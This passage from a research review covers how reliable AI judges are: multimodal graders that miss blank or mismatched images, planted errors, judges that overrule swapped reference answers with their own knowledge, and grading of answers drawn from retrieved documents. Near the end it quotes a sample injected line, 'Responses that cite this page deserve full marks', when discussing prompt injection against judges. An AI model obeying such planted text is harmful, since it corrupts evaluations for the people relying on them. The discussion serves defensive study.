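Much of the bias remains with BIRCH. GPT-4o still has a gap of 44.8 points, and its 45.3% accuracy on misleading pairs is still below chance. On a benchmark with equal numbers of both kinds of pair, it would score about 68%, up from 56%. Zou and colleagues describe two ways the procedure fails. In the first, a false claim gets into the anchor. For example, a chart showed that a performer had 5,200 million likes, and one response said 5.2 million. GPT-4o copied that figure into the anchor and then graded the correct response as wrong.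 In the second, the anchor is accurate but the judge still prefers the fuller response.

### Blank and mismatched images

A judge that compares two responses can always fall back on picking the one that contains more. Lee, Park and Im, also in April 2026, removed that option by having judges score one response at a time, from 1 to 10. Their benchmark, MM-JudgeBias, has 1,804 samples with images from 29 sources. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote questions that need both the text and the image, and twelve annotators rejected any that a reader could answer without the image. Three models of different strength wrote the responses. 26 models served as judges, some tested both with and without a reasoning phase before the verdict, and each ran three times.

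Each judge also scored inputs with the five damaging changes listed earlier and with four harmless ones. The harmless changes add a caption to the question, attach an unrelated image to a text-only task, rotate or recolour the image, or print keywords on it. The figures below for the damaging changes are Bias-Deviation, where 1 means scores fell to the bottom of the scale and 0 means they didn't fall at all. The last column is an average over the four harmless changes, where 1 means scores were perfectly stable.

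| Judge | Black image | Black image, no question | Unrelated image | Unrelated question | Harmless changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.912 | 0.988 | 0.955 | 0.982 | 0.93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.751 | 0.978 | 0.904 | 1.000 | 0.91 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (reasoning) | 0.680 | 0.917 | 0.959 | 0.987 | 0.90 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B (reasoning) | 0.293 | 0.806 | 0.476 | 0.983 | 0.88 |
| o3 | 0.276 | 0.596 | 0.337 | 0.986 | 0.88 |
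| GPT-5.1 | 0.192 | 0.200 | 0.296 | 1.000 | 0.91 |
| LLaVA-Critic-72B | 0.147 | 0.373 | 0.250 | 0.989 | 0.94 |
| Average of all judges | 0.287 | 0.547 | 0.516 | 0.976 | 0.87 |

The judges' scores fell by very different amounts. If every response had originally scored 9, the average after the blackout would be about 1.7 for Gemini 3 Pro and about 7.5 for GPT-5.1. GPT-5.1's scores were almost as high when it was given only the response, without the question or the image.

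General ability doesn't account for this. GPT-5.1 and o3 are strong reasoning models, yet they did worse than Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that scored 0.291 on black images and 0.809 on unrelated ones. Size doesn't reliably help either. LLaVA-Critic-72B did worse than the 7-billion-parameter version on all the damaging changes except the unrelated question. Reasoning before the verdict usually helped. On black images, it raised Claude Opus 4.5 from 0.539 to 0.680 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite from 0.113 to 0.391, but lowered Qwen3-VL-8B from 0.336 to 0.177. Lee, Park and Im suspect that how developers train a model matters more than its general ability.

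In the table, nearly every judge dropped its score to the minimum when the question was unrelated to the response, but scores fell only about half as much on average when the image was unrelated. A judge can notice an unrelated question from the text alone, but has to compare the response with the image to notice that the image is unrelated.

One example shows that a judge may detect a mismatched image and still grade the response anyway. The question asks for the sum of figures from a note at the bottom of a 1970s financial report, and whether that sum matches the budget in the same report. Lee, Park and Im replaced the report with a photograph of elephants. The judge wrote that the image was unrelated but that this didn't affect the task. It then graded the response on whether its arithmetic was consistent, even though the figures could only have come from the missing report.

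Having to give a number was not the main reason for the high scores. Because a scale from 1 to 10 has no room for "cannot tell", Lee, Park and Im repeated the test on three judges with the option to answer "N/A". GPT-5 mini used it in 87% of the cases where both question and image were missing, but in only 9% of those with a black image. It gave a number in the other 91%, and its Bias-Deviation was 0.123, almost the same as the 0.111 it had without the option. Counting each abstention as a full fall to the bottom of the scale raises this to only 0.20. LLaVA-Critic-7B abstained on 5% of black images and Qwen3-VL-8B on 16%.

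Prompting judges to inspect their inputs more carefully had a modest effect. One version of the prompt told the judge to verify the question, the image and the response. A second version also told it to split the task into criteria and inspect each input in turn before giving a score. With the second version, GPT-5 mini's result rose from 0.111 to 0.372 for black images and from 0.183 to 0.399 for unrelated images, still well below Gemini 3 Pro's results without such a prompt. GPT-5 mini also became worse at penalizing unrelated questions (from 0.995 to 0.852) and slightly less stable under harmless changes. Averaged over all nine changes, its reliability rose only from 0.612 to 0.645. Qwen3-VL-8B improved from 0.660 to 0.726, and LLaVA-Critic-7B hardly improved at all, from 0.647 to 0.653.

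Images can also affect verdicts that shouldn't depend on them. In *It's Not What the Image Shows* (2026), thirteen judges labelled text items, first without an image and then with one that either fitted the item or was misleading. Half of the prompts with an image included an instruction to ignore it, and the rest didn't mention it. The paper concludes that the irrelevant images made the judges' labels less stable without adding useful information.

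### Small planted errors

A judge barely has to look at an image to notice that it is black or shows elephants. Real responses more often contain smaller errors, such as a wrong colour or a miscounted object. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether judges catch such errors with a benchmark called FOCUS, which keeps the same image and adds an error to the response. Its four judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3.5-397B, are newer than those in the other two April 2026 studies.

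The FOCUS benchmark has 4,089 altered AI outputs. Of these, 3,097 contain an error that should lower the score, and the other 992 are harmless rewordings or edits. The errors include 1,253 in text about an image. To make the text examples, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote correct responses to 600 questions about images and then altered them in 18 ways, such as replacing one breed of dog with another, swapping "under" for "on top of", or changing a percentage. Human annotators checked each alteration. A second part of the benchmark does the same for image generators, with faults planted in the pictures they produce.

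Khan and colleagues tried several judging formats and defined failure differently for each. A judge that scores one response at a time fails if it gives the correct and the altered response the same score. In a pairwise comparison, a judge fails if it doesn't choose the correct response outright. A judge that is given the correct response as a reference answer fails if it gives the altered one full marks. The table gives failure rates for the text errors. "Named criteria" means that the judge gave separate verdicts on qualities such as trustworthiness and visual grounding, and failed only if it missed the error in every relevant verdict.

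| Format | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-397B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One response, plain prompt | 32.3% | 44.1% | 41.6% | 40.6% |
| One response, named criteria | 27.8% | 28.2% | 24.6% | 33.3% |
| Two responses, plain prompt | 13.1% | 15.7% | 22.8% | 14.3% |
| Two responses, named criteria | 11.6% | 15.7% | 14.5% | 13.7% |
| Correct response as reference | 15.1% | 18.7% | 19.9% | 21.8% |

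Judges were clearly most reliable when comparing two responses. When they scored responses one at a time under the plain prompt, they gave a correct and a faulty response the same score in roughly a third to almost half of cases. Adding a general scoring guide, which describes what deserves a 1 or a 5, didn't help. Claude Opus 4.6 failed more often with such a guide (47.6%) than without it.

The single-response figures probably overstate the judges' performance, because any change in the score counts as success. The next table shows the share of cases in which the score changed, with the harmless edits as the baseline.

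| Judge | Plain prompt: after an error | After a harmless edit | Named criteria: after an error | After a harmless edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.7% | 56.6% | 72.2% | 64.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.9% | 52.2% | 71.8% | 71.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.4% | 56.9% | 75.4% | 73.7% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 59.4% | 50.0% | 66.7% | 57.5% |

GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 changed their scores almost as often after harmless edits as after errors. Named criteria made GPT-5.4's scores change more often in both cases, so their apparent benefit disappears for that judge. A judge that gives several scores has more chances for one of them to change. The 28.2% in the earlier table therefore isn't evidence that GPT-5.4 caught the other 72%. The judges may still have noticed the errors, because their scores may have fallen after errors and moved at random after harmless edits, and a count of changes wouldn't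 show the difference.

The pairwise result is stronger evidence, since a judge that chose at random would fail at least half the time. But these judges also preferred one response in most of the harmless pairs, where they should have called a tie. Under the plain prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro called a tie in only 14.6% of them. A judge can also get some of the planted errors right without the image. One kind of error makes the response contradict itself, for example by describing a bridge as both open and closed. Two others delete an important detail or replace a specific word with a vague one ("a Tesla" becomes "a vehicle"), and together they make up about a tenth of the text errors. A judge that prefers the more informative response will choose correctly on these two. FOCUS didn't test the judges without the image, so its results can't show how many of the successes involved looking at it.

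The design also explains much of the contrast with Zou and colleagues' results. In FOCUS the two responses are nearly identical apart from the error, so the judge can find the difference by reading and then check only that point. In MLLM-as-a-Judge the responses come from different models and differ in length, style and amount of detail, which gives the judge many other reasons to prefer one. Newer models may also be better at this, but the studies had no judge in common. Developers who compare responses from different models should expect results closer to those in MLLM-as-a-Judge, the harder setting.

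When judges scored one response at a time, they were worst at catching errors of visual grounding (what is in the picture, where, and with what attributes) and of interpretation, such as calling a kimono a sari. Text with these errors still reads as fluent and plausible. Judges failed much less often when they compared responses in pairs. For generated images, the hardest errors to catch were violations of physics and common sense, such as a shadow that points towards the light. The easiest were mismatched styles and other clashes within a scene.

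Khan and colleagues checked whether the written justification for each verdict mentioned errors that the verdict missed. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash to search Gemini 3.1 Pro's justifications for any mention of a mistake. This turned up some errors that the score hadn't reflected, more often in single scoring than in pairs, but they added only slightly to the number caught. Most of the errors that Gemini 3.1 Pro failed to penalise were missing from its explanations as well.

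A larger reasoning budget didn't reliably help either. With the most structured prompts, it reduced failures when judges scored single texts about images, but generally increased them when judges compared pairs. Khan and colleagues couldn't see the judges' reasoning and offer no firm explanation.

### Failure to see and failure to weigh

Park and colleagues made the most direct estimate of the two faults in June 2026. They used their direct questions to classify errors on pairs in which one response was correct and the other had only a visual detail wrong. Qwen2.5-VL-7B misranked 30.5% of the pairs, 14.0% through a failure to see and 16.4% through a failure to weigh. For Flex-Judge-VL-7B, a model of the same size trained as a judge, the figures were 9.4% and 14.1%. By this measure, failures to weigh account for somewhat more than half of the errors for both models.

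Park and colleagues also made versions that had faulty reasoning as well as the false visual detail. The untrained judges distinguished these from the correct response more than 80% of the time, but their accuracy fell by over 10 points when the visual detail was the only fault. They were largely rejecting bad responses because of how the text read.

Both of these judges have 7 billion parameters, so the split may be different for larger ones. Khanbayov and Kurban tested a wider range of judges in October 2026 with their swap test. On their two larger datasets, the typical judge acted on 54% of the edits to details that it could read in the original image. Gemini 3.5 Flash, the newest judge they tested, did better than the rest. It detected 87% of false claims on unedited images and scored 0.70 on the swap test, while GPT-4o detected 65% and scored 0.43. But the swap test doesn't distinguish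 edits that a judge never perceived from edits that it perceived and then overruled, so it can't show how many of the remaining failures were of each kind.

They also report a more practical test in which a judge chose among several candidate responses about charts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked a visually wrong response 11% of the time, VisualPRM-8B 42% and Llama 3.2 Vision 71%. Neither the swap test nor the detection rate predicted this order. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made the fewest bad choices despite having one of the lowest swap scores (0.20). With nine judges or fewer, this mismatch could be chance, but it is a reason not to choose a judge on a grounding score alone.

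The evidence leans towards the strongest judges failing to notice errors. In FOCUS, Gemini 3.1 Pro's explanations seldom mentioned the errors it failed to penalize. This is only suggestive, since explanations can mislead, as GPT-4o's did about the open book. The results for generated pictures also point this way. Both candidates are images for the same prompt, so fluent text can't mislead the judge, yet under the plain prompt the four judges failed on 32% to 36% of the pairs, compared with 13% to 23% for text. Asking these judges directly about the details they missed, as Park and colleagues did with the small judges, would settle the matter.

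Studies of models that answer questions instead of judging also find that perception is a serious limit. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a benchmark of intuitive visual reasoning, sorted 8,573 failed first attempts by cause. Errors in perception accounted for 53%, errors in inferring things the picture only implies for 41%, and errors in abstract reasoning for 5%. The most common specific causes were missing a decisive visual cue (21%) and mistaking an object, a person or a person's role for another (20%). The tasks were designed to be hard, so these shares don't apply to ordinary grading, where many claims are easy to check.

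In the same study, when five or more models failed the same task, a median of 80% of them failed for the same reason. If a judge misreads images in the same way as the model it grades, it will approve the mistakes that model tends to make. A panel of judges would then offer less protection than its size suggests, and a procedure such as BIRCH, in which the judge corrects the responses, would leave those mistakes in the anchor.

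Perception is improving with newer models, though unevenly. *HumanSightBench* (November 2026) divides visual perception into 21 abilities. The first eight models tested all failed the same 461 of its 2,876 items (16%) in each of three runs. GPT-6 Astra, added later, came first outright in 11 of the abilities and tied for first in 3, but it trailed Qwen 3.8 Max on colour perception, which a judge needs for verifying details. Better perception should reduce the failures to see, but GPT-5.1's results on black and unrelated images suggest that it may not fix the other failures, since recognising a black image doesn't require sharp perception.

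All of these judging studies use still images. With video, a judge must also follow the order of events, and it may recognise everything in the frames and still get wrong what happened. *Towards Reliable VLM Judges* (2026), also from November, tests something close to this. Its judges assess trajectories, which are records of an agent's successive moves, in a simple simulated grid. Because the simulator provides a record of what happened, the test can change how a trajectory looks without changing the events, or change the events while keeping the presentation the same. A sound judge should keep its verdict in the first case and revise it in the second. The paper also cites earlier findings that harmless changes to video evidence can make judges unreliable. Lee, Park and Im suggest that their measures would also apply to audio, but they did not test this.

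## Do judges follow the reference answers and documents they are given?

Almost any language model can read a reference answer of two or three words, so if a judge marks a matching response wrong, poor perception is unlikely to be the cause. Text evidence is therefore better than images for isolating one of the four faults, in which the judge relies on its parametric knowledge even when the evidence contradicts it.

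In January 2026, Lee and colleagues published a swap test of thirteen judges: three GPT models, three Llama models and seven Qwen models. They took about 1,000 questions each from NQ-Open (general knowledge), SciQ (school science) and PopQA (facts about people and things of varying fame). They took another 452 from FreshQA, whose questions have answers that change at different speeds.

They replaced each reference answer in two main ways. A random swap used another answer of the same type from the same dataset, for example changing the number of University of California campuses from 10 to 126. For a plausible swap, GPT-5 wrote a mistake a person might make, such as that Iceland consists of a series of glaciers instead of volcanoes. GPT-4o then wrote a full-sentence response for each original reference and each swapped one. The judges graded with a widely used prompt from OpenAI's SimpleQA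 benchmark, which allows the verdicts "correct", "incorrect" and "not attempted".

The table gives results for random swaps on SciQ, the hardest case. The last two columns split the accuracy with swapped references into accuracy on false responses and accuracy on true ones. The judge should accept a false response that matches the swapped reference and reject the true response, which no longer matches.

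| Judge | Accuracy, original reference | Accuracy, swapped reference | Accepts false but matching response | Rejects true but non-matching response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | 14.0% | 85.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 97.8% | 56.7% | 32.1% | 81.2% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 98.8% | 91.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0% | 36.2% | 30.3% | 42.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 92.7% | 35.1% | 47.1% | 23.1% |
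| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% | 14.7% | 83.9% |
| Qwen-3-30B, thinking version | 99.0% | 85.2% | 94.4% | 74.6% |
| Qwen-3-4B, thinking version | 98.3% | 58.3% | 92.7% | 24.0% |

### What the judges were doing instead

The last two columns rule out guessing for most of these judges, even where accuracy is near 50%. Four simple rules would produce very different patterns.

| Rule for accepting a response | True response, swapped reference | False response that matches | Accuracy |
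|---|---|---|---|
| It matches the reference | Rejects (right) | Accepts (right) | 100% |
| The judge thinks it is true | Accepts (wrong) | Rejects (wrong) | 0% |
| It matches and seems true | Rejects (right) | Rejects (wrong) | 50% |
| It matches or seems true | Accepts (wrong) | Accepts (right) | 50% |

GPT-4o and Qwen-3-30B come close to following the third rule, rejecting nearly everything when given a swapped reference. GPT-4o accepted 14.0% of the responses that matched the reference and at most 14.5% of those that didn't, so its verdicts depended little, if at all, on whether a response matched. The thinking version of Qwen-3-4B (trained to reason at length before it answers) comes close to following the fourth rule. It accepted nearly every matching response, but also most of the true responses that contradicted the reference.

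Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen-2.5-72B scored well below the 50% that a judge would get on these cases by guessing or by giving the same verdict every time. Their verdicts must therefore depend on something that conflicts with the reference, most likely what the models already know.

A judge that accepts an answer only if it matches the reference and also seems true to the judge will underrate a model whenever the reference is newer than the judge's knowledge. A judge that accepts an answer meeting either condition will give credit for answers the reference was meant to exclude. Two judges with the same accuracy can therefore bias a benchmark's scores in opposite directions.

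Random swaps are also an extreme test, because a reference that gives 126 campuses looks corrupted. The next table shows how many points of accuracy each judge lost under each kind of swap, with the random swap first.

| Judge | SciQ | NQ-Open | FreshQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 48.7 / 22.0 | 37.3 / 13.0 | 32.8 / 8.4 | 27.1 / 10.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 41.1 / 16.4 | 27.2 / 11.0 | 24.8 / 4.4 | 13.0 / 5.9 |
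| GPT-5 | 2.3 / 1.3 | 2.8 / 1.2 | 2.4 / 0.3 | 0.4 / 0.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 59.8 / 13.2 | 33.4 / 3.5 | 26.2 / 1.4 | 13.5 / 0.2 |
| Qwen-3-30B | 49.3 / 19.1 | 28.9 / 5.8 | 28.4 / 1.7 | 13.0 / 1.4 |
| Qwen-3-30B, thinking version | 13.8 / 3.5 | 7.2 / 2.1 | 3.8 / −0.1 | 1.9 / −0.1 |

Plausible swaps are closer to the errors in real references, and outside SciQ most judges lost only a few points on them. GPT-4o was an exception, losing 8 to 22 points.

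A judge can be poor even if swapping the reference lowers its accuracy only slightly. Llama-3.1-8B lost only 9 points on SciQ under plausible swaps, from 73.2% to 64.0%. Its accuracy was already low because it accepted more than half of the plausible false responses even when given the true reference. This is also a failure to use the reference, but the drop in accuracy barely reflects it.

### Strong beliefs and weak ones

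The control described earlier suggests that the thirteen judges were relying on their own knowledge, not just being confused by odd references. In that control, Lee and colleagues used the judge's own answer as the swapped reference. On NQ-Open, it covered between 118 and 453 questions per judge, and accuracy was almost the same with the original and swapped references.

So swapping a reference doesn't confuse the judges by itself. The control also suggests that disagreement alone doesn't make a judge overrule a reference. On these questions, the judge disagrees with the original reference, yet accuracy was no lower with the original than with the swapped one. Judges probably hold their answers only weakly on questions where they differ from the dataset. In one example, the dataset's word for the separation of church and state is "separationism" and GPT-4o's is "secularism", and few graders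 who had thought of the second word would reject the first.

Two further results suggest that the strength of the judge's belief matters. In one test, the swapped reference named either one of the 50 people in PopQA with the most Wikipedia views or one of the 50 with the fewest. The famous names harmed every judge's scoring much more. A model has learned a lot about Dwayne Johnson, including that he didn't play the Elephant Man, but it may have learned nothing about an obscure person whom the reference names as somebody's father. In the other test, the judges followed swapped references most readily on fast-changing facts and least readily on facts that never change. The large losses on SciQ also fit this explanation, since school science is stable and appears throughout the training data.

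Alloula and colleagues found a similar pattern in June 2026, when they tested thirteen judges on safety. One of their datasets has 194 prompts that contain slang or events from after July 2024. Explanations of the new terms raised the judges' average F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, by 0.06, or about 10%. GPT-OSS gained 0.09, while Qwen3 did slightly worse with them. On a second dataset, about regional terms that most of the judges already understood, explanations did not consistently help. The judges also changed more verdicts on prompts whose words were rare in a large web corpus. Word frequency is a rough measure of what a model knows, but the result agrees with the tests on famous names and changing facts.

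Whether a model follows the text it is given can also depend on whether the subject is named or pictured. *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress* (Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick, 2026) tested vision-language models with text that contradicted a known fact about a person, building or artwork. The models often relied more on stored knowledge when they saw a picture of the subject than when they read its name. When asked which country a building was in, Gemma-3-12B gave its stored answer 2% of the time when it read the name and 83% of the time when it saw the picture. Gemma-3-27B showed almost no such difference. The models were answering questions, so it is still unknown whether judges behave the same way when given a pictured subject and a written reference.

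### Reasoning can make it worse

Lee and colleagues tested four prompts meant to make GPT-4o follow the reference when judging. In the direct prompt, they told the judge that the reference may differ from its own knowledge and that only the reference counts. Another prompt adds worked examples with swapped references. With chain-of-thought prompting, the judge writes out its reasoning first. The last version samples several of these chains and takes a majority vote. The table shows how many points of accuracy GPT-4o lost with each prompt.

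| Prompt | NQ-Open, random | SciQ, random | PopQA, random | FreshQA, random | Plausible swaps, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 37.3 | 48.7 | 27.1 | 32.8 | 13.6 |
| Direct instruction | 22.5 | 34.1 | 18.5 | 21.5 | 12.3 |
| Worked examples | 33.3 | 49.2 | 25.9 | 28.4 | 16.0 |
| Chain of thought | 40.3 | 66.2 | 15.7 | 35.0 | 7.6 |
| Chain of thought with voting | 42.7 | 65.4 | 16.7 | 39.6 | 5.7 |

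Directly instructing judges to set their own knowledge aside removed about a third of the loss under random swaps. Part of the original problem was therefore ambiguity, since the standard prompt had no instruction for references that look false. But GPT-4o still lost 34 points on SciQ with the direct instruction.

Chain-of-thought prompting roughly halved the loss under plausible swaps. It also reduced the loss under random swaps on PopQA, but increased it on the other three datasets. On SciQ, GPT-4o lost 66 points with chain-of-thought, so it was right at most 34% of the time with swapped references, compared with about 50% without chain-of-thought. Reasoning had moved it from accepting only answers that were true and matched the reference towards accepting any true answer.

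One example of a judge's written reasoning shows how this happens. The question asks for Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*, and both the swapped reference and the response say Bing Russell. GPT-4o first notes that the reference is incorrect, then that the response repeats the mistake, then that the answer should be Shere Khan, and marks the response incorrect. Each step makes sense if the task is to find the true answer. Writing out the steps gives the judge a chance to recall that answer, which it then uses. When the swapped reference is plausible, the judge may find less to object to and keep to comparing the response with the reference.

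Lee and colleagues read 50 chains of thought from cases in which chain-of-thought prompting had turned a right verdict into a wrong one. In all 50, the judge explicitly appealed to outside knowledge. Because they chose only cases with this error, their findings explain the errors but don't show how common they are.

Renaming the verdicts might help more than adding instructions. Alloula and colleagues gave judges altered safety policies, which are grading rules rather than evidence but conflict with training in a similar way. On their multilingual prompts, the judges changed about 5% of their verdicts when more than 15% should have changed. When the judges sorted the same prompts into "1" and "2", with no mention of safety, they changed more than twice as many. The judges seem to rely on the meaning of "unsafe" they learned in training. They may do the same with "correct" in reference grading,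 because the word ordinarily means "true". A prompt that asks whether two answers are the same or different would avoid the word, although Lee and colleagues didn't test one.

### Do stronger judges do better?

Lee and colleagues conclude that the fault persists as judges become more capable, but their data support only the narrower claim that it persists as judges get larger. On NQ-Open with random swaps, the Qwen-2.5 judges lost 23.7 points at 7 billion parameters, 30.4 at 32 billion and 24.2 at 72 billion. The ordinary version of Qwen-3 lost 23.7 points at 4 billion and 28.9 at 30 billion. Larger judges store more knowledge that can lead them to overrule the reference.

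GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any dataset, while GPT-4o lost up to 48.7. Most of GPT-5's remaining errors on SciQ came from accepting true responses that the reference contradicted. Reasoning training also appears to help. The thinking version of Qwen-3-30B lost 13.8 points on SciQ, compared with 49.3 for the ordinary version. At 4 billion parameters, the thinking version lost 40.0 points and the ordinary one 44.3, so such training isn't always enough. It is unclear why trained reasoning would help when prompted reasoning hurt GPT-4o. The two comparisons use different models, and training may teach a model to keep to the stated task as well as to think for longer.

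Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) provide a possible counterexample in *Task Matters*. They first established the answer each of six models consistently gave to a question, then gave the model passages that agreed with that answer, contradicted it plausibly or contradicted it absurdly. When told to answer only from the passage, GPT-5.2, the newest model, was about 31 points less accurate with absurd passages than with passages that agreed with its answer. For Qwen2.5-14B, an older open-weight model, the drop was about 46 points. Sun and colleagues nonetheless suggest that bias in judges may grow as models get stronger.

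That inference goes beyond their evidence, because GPT-5.2 was answering questions, not grading. It also made the opposite error. When told to ignore the passage and rely on its own knowledge, its accuracy was 89.2% with an agreeing passage, 71.8% with an absurd one and 33.7% with a plausible one. A model that always relied on its memory would have done well on this second task. GPT-5.2 had trouble using whichever source the instructions named.

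In the same study, contradictory passages hardly affected models that only had to copy out a sentence, which could reconcile the two results. Checking whether a short response names the same person as a reference is close to copying, while drawing an answer from an absurd passage requires the model to reason as though the passage were true. Grading may have been more like copying for GPT-5. If so, long responses and references that need interpretation would be a harder test for it than these datasets were.

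Sun and colleagues tested only one judge, GPT-4o, on 50 examples. They measured its agreement with human annotators using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.79 between GPT-4o and the annotators, and 0.90 among the annotators themselves. If there were two equally common verdicts, that difference would amount to about three of the 50 examples, so its size is uncertain. In one disagreement, a passage says that people can treat toothache at home and recommends sandpaper and motor oil. The reference answer to whether home treatment is possible is "Yes", and the response agrees but repeats the dangerous advice. GPT-4o marked the response incorrect because the advice was harmful.

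GPT-5's result therefore deserves more weight than GPT-5.2's for grading short answers. The tendency to ignore the reference was severe in many judges from 2024 and 2025, but nearly absent in at least one model from August 2025. GPT-4o may not follow the reference when used as a verifier.

### Should a judge defer to its evidence?

As the toothache case shows, a judge can have good reason to reject a reference answer, because following a false one means rewarding a false response. On this view, GPT-4o's refusal to accept Bing Russell as Mowgli's enemy is a strength.

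The objection doesn't distinguish whether a response agrees with the evidence from whether it is true. A judge can assess both, but a single verdict of "correct" doesn't show which one it assessed. The strongest argument for having judges defer to the reference is that someone who knows the verdict means agreement can later correct a bad reference and recompute the scores. If the verdict mixes agreement with the judge's opinion, nobody can separate the two afterwards.

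A judge's opinion is also often worse than the reference. Suppose 4 of 100 references are wrong, and the judge disputes 10, including 3 of the 4. If it overrules all 10, it corrects three verdicts and makes seven wrong. In practice, GPT-5's own answers differed from the reference on 351 of 1,000 questions in NQ-Open, 204 in PopQA and 100 in SciQ. Some of those references may be wrong or only one of several good answers, but a judge that overruled the reference every time they differed would change what the benchmark measures.

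A judge should not defer to the evidence it is given when that evidence is also being checked. A fact-checker that finds a web page supporting a claim still has to decide whether the page is reliable. What the judge should report depends on how the verdict will be used.

| Purpose of the verdict | What it should measure | What to do when the judge disputes the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring a benchmark with checked references | Agreement with the reference | Grade by the reference and flag the question |
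| Testing a model on deliberately false premises | Agreement with the reference | Set the judge's own knowledge aside |
| Checking a summary or an answer drawn from documents | Support in the documents | Report unsupported claims, including true ones |
| Grading facts that change | Truth on a stated date | Obtain a newer source |
| Checking claims against web pages | Truth | Weigh the sources and allow "cannot tell" |
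| Training a model on references of uncertain quality | Truth, as far as possible | Leave the example out until someone has checked it |

Benchmark references can go out of date. Suppose a reference from 2023 names a company's chief executive, who left in 2025. If a newer model names the successor, a judge that follows the reference marks the answer wrong. Letting the judge overrule the reference helps only if the judge's own knowledge is newer, and a judge trained in 2023 would make the same mistake with more confidence. Dating every reference and searching for newer sources is safer than relying on the judge's own knowledge. The judges that Lee and colleagues tested followed the reference most on fast-changing facts, where references go out of date soonest. They followed it least on settled science, where a reference that conflicts with a well-known fact is probably wrong. As a way of finding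 the truth, this behaviour is therefore better on science than the judges' scores suggest, and worse on current affairs.

Documents can also contain text addressed to the judge, such as a retrieved page that includes the sentence "Responses that cite this page deserve full marks". The judge should accept what a document reports about its subject, for the purpose of the comparison, but it shouldn't obey instructions in the document, because only the person running the evaluation has the authority to give them. Sun and colleagues warn that methods which push a model to rely on its context could make such attacks, known as prompt injection, more effective. Alloula and colleagues give a similar warning about adaptable judges. They found that irrelevant explanations caused no notable drop in performance, but text written to mislead is a much greater threat than irrelevant text.

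Telling a judge to disregard suspicious text may not be enough. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell to 33.7% even though it had been told to ignore the passage. For the smaller models in the same study, adding an explanation of why the passage was right lowered accuracy further. Qwen2.5-7B, told to use only its own knowledge, scored 48.5% when the passage was a plausible contradiction and 28.1% when an explanation was added. A judge should therefore receive documents in a clearly marked place, after a separate filter has checked them for instructions.

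### Answers drawn from retrieved documents

In retrieval-augmented generation, a system searches for documents and gives them to a model, which writes a response from them. To score the response, a judge has to check many sentences against several pages, which is much harder than matching a name. Xu and colleagues built ContextualJudgeBench in 2025 to test judges on this task. It has 2,000 pairs of responses in eight parts of about 250, with documents of up to nearly 10,000 tokens.

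The judges had to apply four criteria in order. If one response declines to answer, the judge decides whether declining was right. If both responses answer, it prefers the one the documents support. If both have equal support, it prefers the more complete one, and if they are equally complete, the more concise. Each judge saw every pair twice, with the order of the responses reversed, and had to be right both times, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time.

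| Judge | Answerable question | Unanswerable question | Supported answer | Supported summary | Concise answer | Average of all eight parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 96.0% | 48.4% | 84.4% | 59.2% | 15.3% | 55.3% |
| o3-mini | 95.2% | 34.4% | 76.4% | 58.0% | 20.8% | 52.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.0% | 52.0% | 72.0% | 50.4% | 20.4% | 51.9% |
| SFRJudge-70B | 87.6% | 32.4% | 60.8% | 54.8% | 44.7% | 51.4% |
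| GPT-4o | 64.0% | 52.0% | 68.0% | 50.8% | 12.9% | 45.8% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 59.6% | 48.0% | 58.0% | 48.4% | 15.7% | 43.4% |
| Skywork-70B | 82.4% | 11.2% | 48.0% | 47.6% | 21.6% | 39.6% |

The best judge, o1, averaged 55%, but this understates how well it used the documents. Conciseness lowered the average, and a judge can fail on conciseness because it favors longer answers, much as judges of images favored the more informative response. On the four parts about refusals and support, o1 averaged 72%.

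The first two columns come closest to a swap test. In both, the judge chooses between a substantive response and a refusal, and the correct choice depends on whether the documents contain the answer. A judge that always preferred the substantive response would score 100% in the first column and 0% in the second. Skywork-70B, a model trained as a judge, comes close to this with 82.4% and 11.2%. Llama-3.1-70B, the general model it is built on, scored 59.6% and 48.0%. Xu and colleagues suspect that training as a judge causes the problem. Ordinary preference data probably contain few cases in which the best response is to refuse because the documents lack the answer, so a judge learns to prefer substantive responses. The questions in the two columns come from different datasets, so some of the difference may be due to their difficulty.

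Judges can also choose the correct answer for the wrong reason. Xu and colleagues had GPT-4o read the explanations of six judges and decide whether each correct verdict was based on the right criterion. Accuracy fell by about 20 points when they counted only the verdicts that were. The judges usually gave the right reasons for verdicts on refusals and support, but the wrong ones for completeness and conciseness. GPT-4o is a questionable choice for this check because its own accuracy was 45.8%.

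Naming the one criterion that mattered in each part brought only small improvements. Taking a majority vote over ten samples from the same judge rarely helped, and a vote among three different judges didn't help either. The three judges' verdicts agreed little more than chance would predict, so a vote had little shared signal to recover.

MiniCheck-7B, which is trained to detect unsupported claims, did well at that task, picking the supported response in 83.2% of the answer pairs and 70.4% of the summary pairs. Its summary score is higher than o1's 59.2%, but MiniCheck scores each response separately, so the order of the responses can't affect its result and guessing would give it 50%. It scored only 20.4% on unanswerable questions. A system could use such a detector to check whether responses are supported and use another method to judge refusals.

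### Reward models for retrieved documents

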